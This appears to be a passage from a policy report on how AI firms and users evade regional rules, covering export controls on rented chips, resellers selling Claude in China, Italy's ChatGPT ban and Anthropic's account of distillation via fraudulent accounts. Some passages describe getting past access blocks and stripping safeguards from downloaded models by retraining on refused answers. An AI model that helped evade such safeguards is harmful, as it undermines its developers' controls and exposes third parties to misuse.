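Differences between versions of a product also help to identify the cause of a delay. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which ranked as the most capable model for part of that time, but European software developers could build on the model from the day it launched in the US. A ban on the model itself would have delayed both kinds of access, so the obstacle was probably specific to the consumer product.

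Apple announced in June 2026 that Siri AI, its new assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software update, though Europeans would still get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay to the DMA, which covers the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's. The AI Act would apply to the assistant on any device, so Apple's choice of devices supports its claim that the DMA was the reason.

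Apple may still have had a choice under the DMA. Apple says EU regulators wanted it to give rival assistants nearly unlimited access to users' devices as soon as Siri AI launched. It says it offered to launch while phasing in a safer form of access over 18 months, and that the Commission refused. But this is Apple's account, and Apple was also protecting its own assistant from competitors. The Commission may have thought the DMA should prevent an 18-month head start.

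Companies hold products back from parts of the US for similar reasons. In 2024 Meta excluded Texas and Illinois, as well as the EU and UK, from a test of facial recognition for verifying identity, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024).

Delays have become less common. GovAI found that in the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from the EU or UK or released one late there, though some models went only to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that US national security policy may now limit Europe's access to the best models more than European regulation does.

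### Chips rented abroad

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for four years Chinese developers could legally use the same chips in other countries. A data-centre company in, say, Malaysia bought the chips and installed them there. A Chinese developer rented time on them over the internet, sent its data and code, and received a trained model without the chips ever entering China.

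This was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity remotely. That was more than a decade before the chip restrictions. BIS repeated the conclusion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

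BIS closed most of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated aim is to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). Anyone who exports or transfers the chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

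Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

By the standards of leading developers, 760 H100s is a small number. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and would need more than a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the training compute above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A Chinese developer can still rent enough chips to train smaller models or serve a modest number of users.

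Splitting the work among several data centres won't help a developer much to stay under the limit. BIS counts facilities together if they are networked to share work as a single system, and training one large model across them would require roughly that. The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer. A developer could rent chips below the limit at several unconnected sites and use each site for separate tasks, but that would be more useful for running finished models than for training a new one.

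The same rule adds licence requirements for sending chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. BIS cited the risk that chips sent to those countries would end up elsewhere. BIS also formally repealed most of a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports worldwide, including exports of some models' trained parameters. The government had never enforced that rule.

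The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a company can evade it more easily by moving than by renting. As the rule is worded, a company that moves its ultimate parent and headquarters from China to Singapore, as Manus did, would no longer count as Chinese. The US has therefore given Chinese developers another reason to leave, a few months after China showed that it would try to stop them.

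### Rules tied to market access

A developer that moves its headquarters can keep its customers, but one that leaves a market can't. This is the main argument for attaching AI rules to the places where companies sell. Suppose a developer earns a yearly profit of *P*, a share *s* of it in markets that require certain safety measures. If it moves to a country without those rules and gives up the measures, it saves *K* a year but loses access to the regulated markets. Moving pays only if

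*K* > *s* × *P*

If an AI developer makes $400 million in profit and would save $50 million by moving, it gains from the move only if the regulated markets it would lose provide less than 12.5% of its profit. A single small country therefore can't impose much on the developer, but the US, the EU or a large group of countries can.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that enforce them. It would assess each country's regulation, not individual companies. Participating countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. A country with lax rules would then have little to offer developers, because companies based there would lose customers and perhaps access to chips.

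Aviation works in a similar way. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country doesn't meet international safety standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the US. An airline can't avoid the ban by being careful, so it has reason to want better regulation at home.

Countries often fail to punish those that break international agreements, because each would rather leave the burden to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a country that doesn't enforce them risks facing them itself. They cite a study that found international treaties were much more likely to work as intended if they had a trade component.

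Certified countries would also license domestic models trained with more than a set amount of computing, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The report gives 10<sup>24</sup> operations as an example limit for models and 1,000 chips for data centres. Such limits go out of date quickly. The 760 H100s that a Chinese developer may still rent could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 38 days. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would have to adjust the limit as training methods improved.

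The plan has serious enforcement problems. Unlike an airliner, which has to land somewhere, a model can be sent across a border as a file or used through a web address. Even according to the proposal, software is harder to control than physical goods. Open-weight models are harder still, because there may be no seller to exclude once people have copied the parameters. Regulators would also have difficulty telling whether a factory had used an uncertified model to design a product.

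The countries with the most advanced AI may not want to join the agreement. Governments might use inspections to learn rivals' secrets, so the plan has each government inspect its own leading developers. But other countries then have to trust those inspections. If an important country left, others might follow. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, reply that a few major countries could start without waiting for wide agreement. That would work only if their combined markets were large enough to make *s* high for most developers.

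There is also no common standard to certify against. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all the jurisdictions it examined regulate the same subjects in similar terms, but differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model together with a numerical threshold. A model could therefore be covered in one country and exempt in another, even if both want to prevent the same harm.

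The argument is weakest for developers that earn little from the regulated markets. A Chinese developer that sells mainly at home can ignore a ban on exports to Europe. A developer could also build a dangerous model for its own use, or have one stolen, without selling anything. In those cases, controls on chips or direct regulation by the home government would probably work better.

### Whether AI developers behave like exchanges

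After losing its American customers, Polymarket kept an offshore exchange open to everyone else. AI developers also turn to other countries when a government cuts them off from money or hardware that they can't easily replace at home. Manus moved abroad for American capital, and Chinese developers rented computers abroad to use American chips.

Unwelcome rules in a foreign market have not had the same effect. Meta and Apple left Europeans out of some launches and kept selling elsewhere, without setting up a foreign affiliate to escape the rules. They did not need to restructure because Europe was neither their home nor their only large market, whereas Polymarket had lost its home market and needed another.

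American developers might be more likely to follow Polymarket abroad if they faced a strict rule at home. But if the rule covered everyone who sold to Americans, moving would help only developers willing to give up American customers or serve them illegally. Polymarket reportedly kept many American traders despite its geoblock. An AI company that sells to large businesses would find it harder to keep its American customers this way, since a bank or hospital is unlikely to disguise its location to buy software.

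The exchanges' history also suggests that companies return when they can get a useful licence, as Polymarket did in 2025. This is hard to test for AI, which has no equivalent of the CFTC's exchange licence. A developer doesn't need a federal licence to sell a chatbot in the US. In the EU it must meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval before launching. China comes closer because developers must register many public chatbots with the authorities. None of these systems offers a single approval that protects the holder from other regulators, as Kalshi says its federal licence does.

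Narrower licences exist for exports. *US Lifts Export Restrictions On Anthropic Mythos And Fable Models* (Ubergizmo, 2026) describes the June order against Anthropic as a licensing requirement. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July, after the government revoked the requirement. Anthropic restored access quickly once it was allowed to, but it had never moved or chosen to leave the affected customers.

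Europe is a closer parallel. Meta's chatbots and Apple Intelligence eventually launched there, and GovAI found fewer delays over time. One possible reason is that regulators clarified how data-protection law applied to AI, which would have given companies some of the certainty that a licence provides. The companies may also have become better at compliance and more eager to sell everywhere. GovAI mentions both explanations, but its data don't show how much each contributed.

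The new chip rule may provide a better test. Data centres that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If BIS refuses, they must stop supplying them or risk losing access to American chips. Their Chinese customers could then use Chinese chips, train smaller models or try to move their headquarters abroad. If many moved their headquarters, that would be strong evidence that developers relocate for computing power, though the Chinese government might block the moves.

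## How users reach AI models that are closed to them

Anthropic doesn't sell its AI model, Claude, in China, and the Chinese government bans it along with other foreign AI services, according to *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), a study of Chinese university students. But a programmer in Shanghai can still buy access from a reseller. In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models.

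Americans who want to trade on Polymarket's offshore exchange usually have to get past its geoblock themselves. AI users can pay someone else to get past an AI service's block, so the block can fail even if the users have no technical skill.

### What the blocks check

People needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account for early versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, according to *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024). A phone number is harder to replace than an internet address but much easier than a legal identity. Paid services also require a payment method that the developer accepts. Anthropic uses identity verification too, according to a spokesperson quoted in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*.

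None of these checks would stop a Chinese company from opening an office in Singapore and buying Claude there. Anthropic closed that route in September 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. A Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Beijing firm would lose access even if all its staff work in Singapore.

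Anthropic cited national security as its reason. It argued that authoritarian governments can legally force companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies, according to The Decoder, a technology publication. The US rule on rented chips also depends on who owns a customer, not just where the customer is.

An ownership rule is harder to enforce than a geoblock, because the developer has to find out who owns each customer. By July 2026, Ant Group and ByteDance, two large Chinese technology companies, had reportedly reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). Anthropic responded by stepping up detection. The reports rest on unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude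 AI* (2026).

### Buying access from a reseller

A reseller buys access in a permitted country and sells it to people elsewhere. The customer sends a question to the reseller, which forwards it to the developer and passes back the answer. The developer sees the reseller's location, payment details and identity, but not the customer's. If the developer made its identity checks stricter, it would therefore still be checking the reseller, which may pass.

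A barred trader who uses another person's prediction market account must trust that person with the stake and any winnings, while someone who buys AI access from a reseller risks only a small prepaid balance and the privacy of their questions. One reseller can also serve thousands of customers, so each pays only a small part of the cost of getting past the block.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, reports that resellers offer Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. They can charge so little only if they pay less than the official price themselves or supply a cheaper product than the one they advertise.

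Some resellers may well be supplying cheaper models than the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested three of the most popular, checking 24 combinations of reseller and model. In 11 of them, the answers failed a test that identifies a model by the way it responds. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

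The test's identifications are probable rather than certain, and the results may not hold for the other 14 resellers. A cheated customer would have little recourse, because individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

People can also connect to a blocked service directly. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) found that 10 of 15 commercial circumvention services tested from Beijing could reach Google's Gemini.

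### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy was the first good test of what happens when people lose access to an AI service they already use. Its data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT around 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. The ban ended about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's ban affected programmers who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. GitHub publishes a timed record of activity on public projects, so they could compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries before and after the ban. For example, if the share of programmers active on a given day fell by three percentage points in Italy and one point elsewhere, they would estimate that the ban lowered it by two points.

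The first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), covered more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. It measured output by releases, which are versions of a program ready for other people to install. On an average day 2.4% of users published one. The paper found that the ban reduced that by 1.2 percentage points, or about 50%, in the first two business days, and that output then recovered. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

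The researchers have since replaced that paper, and the 50% fall is not in the new one. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, and their estimate makes a fall of more than about 4% in the share of users active each day unlikely. Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other open tasks), but less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban.

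The increase is plausible because ChatGPT often gave programmers wrong answers in 2023, and beginners may have lost more time to its mistakes than they saved. However, the researchers counted anyone who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, which is a rough measure. Models have since become much better at programming, so a ban today would probably hurt programmers more.

A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% just after the ban began. Both studies could be right, since they measured different things, but together they make a lasting collapse in output very unlikely. Programmers also had alternatives such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that was built on OpenAI's technology but not covered by the ban.

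The evidence that people tried to get around the ban is more consistent. Both versions of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper compare Italy with the rest of the EU, using Google searches and data from Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses.

| Measure | Estimated effect of the ban in Italy |
|---|---|
| Google searches about VPNs, first working day | Up 52.2 points |
| Google searches about VPNs, average for the working week | Up 20.6 points |
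| Users of Tor's unlisted entry points, average for the week | Up about 9.4% |
| Users of Tor's ordinary entry points, average for the week | No clear change |

The search figures use Google's index, which compares each day's searches with the busiest day in the period, so they don't show what share of all Italian searches were about VPNs. The jump faded within days, possibly because people had found a VPN and stopped looking. But searches show only interest, and nobody counted how many Italians kept using ChatGPT.

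The Italian case supports the idea that habit matters for prediction markets. Italian users lost a service they already used, so they had a reason to act at once. The case is weaker evidence about people who have never had legal access, such as most users in China.

### How much use gets through

One way to measure ChatGPT use in countries where it was never legally available is to look for signs of it in scientists' papers. Bao and colleagues trained a program to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, partly from its frequent use of words such as "delve". They applied the program to preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them.

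By August 2023, ChatGPT had helped write an estimated 22.29% of preprints from China and 11.07% of those from countries with legal access. China's first major legal alternative, Baidu's Ernie Bot, did not open to the public until the end of that month, so it can't explain the difference.

This doesn't mean that a ban increases use. Chinese scientists have more reason than Americans to ask for help with written English, and might have used ChatGPT even more without the restrictions. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for the language difference by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the restricted ones. This helps, but scientists in South Korea and China may differ in other ways, such as how much pressure they face to publish.

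The method also detects only the use of ChatGPT to write abstracts, so it would miss a scientist who used it to write code but wrote the abstract without it. Scientists are probably better than most people at finding ways around a block. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI's early restrictions did not keep use by Chinese scientists low. OpenAI tightened those restrictions in July 2024, after the period the study covers.

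Zhang and colleagues identified 92 papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 whose published code called commercial language models. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one unofficial reseller. Across all the papers they eventually found, most authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. Some may have chosen a reseller for its price, so this use may not all be leakage.

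Developers have better data but publish little of it. Anthropic's share prospectus discloses that customers it later found to have broken its usage policies or commercial terms provided about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude account bans. TMTPost puts revenue for the period at about $33 billion, so these customers paid roughly:

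- Low: 5% × $33 billion = $1.65 billion
- High: 7% × $33 billion = $2.31 billion

TMTPost infers that Chinese users account for much of this money. That is plausible, but the figure covers every kind of violation, including fraud and harmful uses. It also leaves out anyone Anthropic hasn't caught. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't break that count down by reason either.

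Even the high figure is far below Harry Crane's estimate that Americans did about 30% of the trading on Polymarket's offshore exchange, but the two aren't comparable because Crane tried to estimate all American trading, while Anthropic reported only the violators it had identified. Resellers that get access cheaply could also account for a larger share of use than of revenue.

Offshore exchanges and AI companies both lose money when they enforce their rules, which gives them a reason to tolerate barred customers. Anthropic has warned investors that tighter enforcement could affect its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). But Anthropic has a stronger reason than an offshore exchange to exclude some barred customers, because its customers can use Claude to build a competitor.

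### A ban on one function

A government can also leave an AI service available and ban one thing it does. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into nude or sexual images without their consent. The same provisions ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The ban covers apps made for this purpose, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that it also covers companies that put an AI system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A general image generator therefore needs safeguards, even if nearly all its customers use it lawfully. The ban also applies to "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system, but the AI Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who makes such images for personal use isn't covered,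 though they may break other laws.

Most users lose nothing from a ban on a single function, so they have no reason to get around it. That is a major advantage over Italy's approach, which took ChatGPT away from everyone in the country because of how OpenAI handled personal data. Users who want the banned function may still look for it elsewhere, as Americans did when licensed exchanges couldn't offer contracts on wars.

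In late December 2025, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce thousands of sexualised images, many of real women. X first restricted image editing to paying users, but TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the restriction blocked free users only in public replies. Free users could still edit images through X's desktop site, its app and the separate Grok app.

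In mid-January X announced two broader limits, according to the German broadcaster DW. Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, wherever the user was. Grok would also refuse to generate new images of real people in such clothing, but only where such images were illegal.

A VPN can defeat only the second limit, the geoblock. A user in Britain, where the block applies, can appear to be in a country without it. The block also depends only on the user's location, so it doesn't stop someone who really is in that country from legally making an image of a British woman and sending it to her colleagues. The worldwide limit avoids both problems if it works, but a day after the announcement, multiple reports suggested that it didn't yet work, according to The Washington Times (2026).

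There seem to be no published figures on how many such images people made with Grok after the limits, or how many people switched to other tools. The EU ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. A useful study would count images across many services, because a fall on X alone could mean people had moved elsewhere.

### Models that cannot be recalled

Every barrier described so far depends on a company that can refuse a request. An open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, so no company can refuse the user's requests. The developer can stop offering the file, but it can't delete the copies people have downloaded or fix a dangerous flaw in them.

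The model files are small enough to share easily. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The main cost is a computer with enough memory to run the model at a useful speed, which users can rent if they don't own one.

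A regional block on an open-weight model is weak. Meta withheld Llama 4 from Europe, but one person who downloaded the model legally in the US could have copied it for people there. The block would matter more to a European bank, which needs a valid licence to use the model, than to a hobbyist.

Safeguards are easier to remove from a downloaded model than from one its developer hosts. The developer can check requests and answers with separate filters and ban users who keep trying to get around them. Someone who downloads a model can run it without those filters and retrain it on examples of the answers it used to refuse.

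An open-weight model keeps all its abilities when someone copies it, unlike an exchange. Anyone can copy Polymarket's software, but the copy has no traders, no money and no way to pay winners.

Regulators can still act before the developer releases the model, or against companies that build products on it. The EU's nudification ban can apply to a company that sells Europeans a simple phone app built on an open-weight image model. Since many people would never install a model themselves, removing such apps could prevent a lot of harm even though the model remains available. There is little evidence yet on how much harm this would prevent.

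### Distillation

A company that can't get the parameters of a rival's stronger model can write many questions, collect that model's answers, and train its own model to reproduce them. This is called distillation. For example, if the stronger model's answer continues with the word "therefore" and the weaker model gave that word a probability of 5%, training adjusts the weaker model's parameters to raise that probability. Training repeats this for every word in every answer.

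A company can also use the stronger model as a grader. The company's weaker model produces several answers, the stronger model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weaker model can improve this way without copying any particular text.

Distillation is often legal, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's models without permission, and Fortune (2026) reports disagreement about where illicit distillation ends and normal industry practice begins.

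In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
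| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using software tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says the developers reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers. A single request looked harmless, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same few abilities, revealed the campaigns.

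These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has a commercial and political interest in them. It supports US limits on chip exports to China, and argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. It doesn't estimate how much the campaigns improved the three developers' models. Its claim that such campaigns take place has some support. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In June, Anthropic accused companies affiliated with Alibaba of similar conduct.

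ChinaTalk argues that descriptions like Anthropic's misread the resellers. It describes a much larger market that serves mostly ordinary Chinese developers and a handful of AI laboratories. If so, shutting down a reseller would hurt many people who have nothing to do with distillation, and their demand would soon support another reseller.

Because of distillation, a count of barred users can also miss many people who use a closed model's abilities indirectly. The 24,000 accounts are a small share of Anthropic's total, but the models trained with their help could serve millions of people who never tried to reach Claude. If a developer releases such a model as open weights, its abilities spread, in Anthropic's words, "beyond any single government's control". The closest parallel in prediction markets is reading an offshore exchange's prices without trading there, though copied prices are out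 of date within minutes. A distilled model keeps working even after Anthropic has closed every account that contributed to it.

### What carries over from prediction markets

AI users decide whether to get around a block in much the same way as traders do, but buying from a reseller adds one complication, because the product may be fake. If *r* is the chance that the reseller supplies a worse model, the user crosses when

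(1 − *r*) × *B* > *C* + *q* × *F*

As before, *B* is the extra benefit over the best legal option, *C* is the cost of access and *q* × *F* is the expected loss or penalty.

Suppose a programmer in China values Claude at $500 a year more than a free domestic model. A reseller charges $120, and there is a 20% chance that the reseller disappears with the programmer's $50 balance, an expected loss of $10. If there is also a 46% chance that the model is fake and no better than the free one, the expected benefit is 0.54 × $500, or $270, which is still more than the total cost of $130. If domestic models improve until Claude is worth only $200 more, the expected benefit falls to $108 and the programmer stops buying.

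A good legal alternative should therefore reduce leakage in AI, as it should in prediction markets, but there is no strong evidence that it does in either industry. Americans' offshore trading seems to have grown even as licensed exchanges expanded, and the resale market for Claude was busy in 2026 despite years of competition from Chinese models.

AI models don't depend on liquidity as prediction markets do. Blocking half of an exchange's customers may lead others to leave, because trading becomes more expensive. If a block removes half of a model's barred users, the rest get the same answers as before, and perhaps get them faster because fewer people are competing for the same chips. Partial enforcement therefore can't set off a further decline by itself, and a reseller can survive with few customers.

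AI services still benefit from having more customers, whose payments and feedback help developers improve their models. But those improvements take months and help the next model more than the current one, so an individual user has little reason to choose a service because it is popular.

The table sets out the other main differences.

| | Offshore exchange | Blocked AI service, through a reseller | Downloaded model |
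|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse the user | The exchange | The reseller; the developer can ban the reseller | Nobody, after the download |
| Record of use | Public ledger of trades | Private records of the reseller and developer | Only what the user keeps |
| Needs other users | Yes | No | No |
| Who is most exposed to harm | The trader, and anyone affected by insider trading | The user, the developer or third parties | The user or third parties |

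Leakage is harder to measure in AI because so much AI use is private. Even on Polymarket, where every trade is public, researchers disagree about how many trades came from Americans. Anthropic has records of its traffic, but when people buy access through a reseller, it sees the reseller instead of the customer. Use of a downloaded model may leave no record outside the user's home. Download counts don't measure use, since one person may download a model ten times and never run it, while a single copy may serve a whole company. If use of hosted services falls after a ban, a regulator can't tell whether people stopped using the models or switched to ones on their own computers.

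The biggest difference may be who gets hurt. Most offshore traders risk their own money, although insider trading and bets on military secrets can harm others. An AI user can harm people who took no part in the decision to use the model, such as a scam victim or a woman whose photograph someone alters.

The value of an imperfect block depends on which users it deters. Suppose a service has 1,000 barred users, ten of whom want to harm someone. A block deters 90% of the ordinary users but only 20% of the harmful ones, who are more determined. The total number of users falls by 89%, to 107, but the number of harmful users falls only from ten to eight. Researchers who measured only total use would judge the block a success, even though most of the danger remained.

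When harm comes from casual users, a barrier that determined people can easily get around may still prevent most of it. Many people who asked Grok to undress someone probably did so because it took a few seconds on a site they already had open, and probably would not have installed another program to do it.

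## Federal and state rules for AI compared with the prediction-market fight

A company can escape a state's rules without moving its offices, servers or customers if it persuades a court that only the federal government may regulate it. Kalshi has tried this since 2025, using its CFTC licence as a defence against state gambling law. This is a second kind of jurisdiction-shopping, in which a company chooses between two regulators that both claim power over the same place. Banks have long had a similar choice between a state and a federal charter.

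AI developers can't do this yet. No federal agency licenses AI models for sale in the US, so developers who want a single federal regulator have to ask Congress to create one. The main American safety rules for the most advanced models are state laws.

### The California and New York laws

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and protect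 employees who raise concerns.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, covers much the same companies and also requires a published safety plan.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

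Neither law makes a developer get approval before releasing a model. Illinois lawmakers passed a third frontier law, SB 315, in 2026.

### The executive order

In 2025 Congress twice considered overriding state AI laws. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any law regulating AI, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers opposed it, and the final budget bill did not include it. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

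President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. California was especially exposed because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

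The order can't override SB 53 by itself. The Constitution gives valid federal law priority over state law, but Congress makes that law. A president's order mostly governs how federal agencies use the powers they already have. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush did not override Texas's limits on criminal appeals, even though Bush was trying to carry out an international court's judgment.

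An agency can displace state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress gave it. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a leaked draft of the order, which called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission regulates communications networks, so it would have to show a court which statute lets it regulate how a company reports on an AI model. The CFTC has an easier case because the Commodity Exchange Act plainly lets it write rules for licensed exchanges. Its dispute with the states is about how far that power extends.

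There seem to be no reports of a federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the Justice Department has commented on a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI brought against Minnesota. The state's new law bars websites and apps from letting users "nudify" images with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. According to xAI's complaint, as summarised in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), a platform can be liable even if it didn't know what a user had made. On 18 August the department told the court that the law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

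xAI's own case rests on free speech, not preemption. The trial judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. An appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on 2 October. If xAI eventually wins on free-speech grounds, Congress might be unable to pass a similar law either. A preemption ruling would leave Congress free to do so.

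### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The proposals differ most in what the federal government would do in return for displacing state law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, but not state laws on AI use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Senate negotiators have a separate draft, which Stan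 (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

| Proposal | New federal rules | State laws displaced |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | None | Nearly all laws regulating AI, for ten years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Requirements for frontier developers | Laws on developing models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Risk plans, independent audits, incident reports | Frontier laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
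| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | State AI laws |

None of these had become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and Democrats will control the next Congress.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law describes, and only if that risk came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

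Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that under the draft bill, a court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

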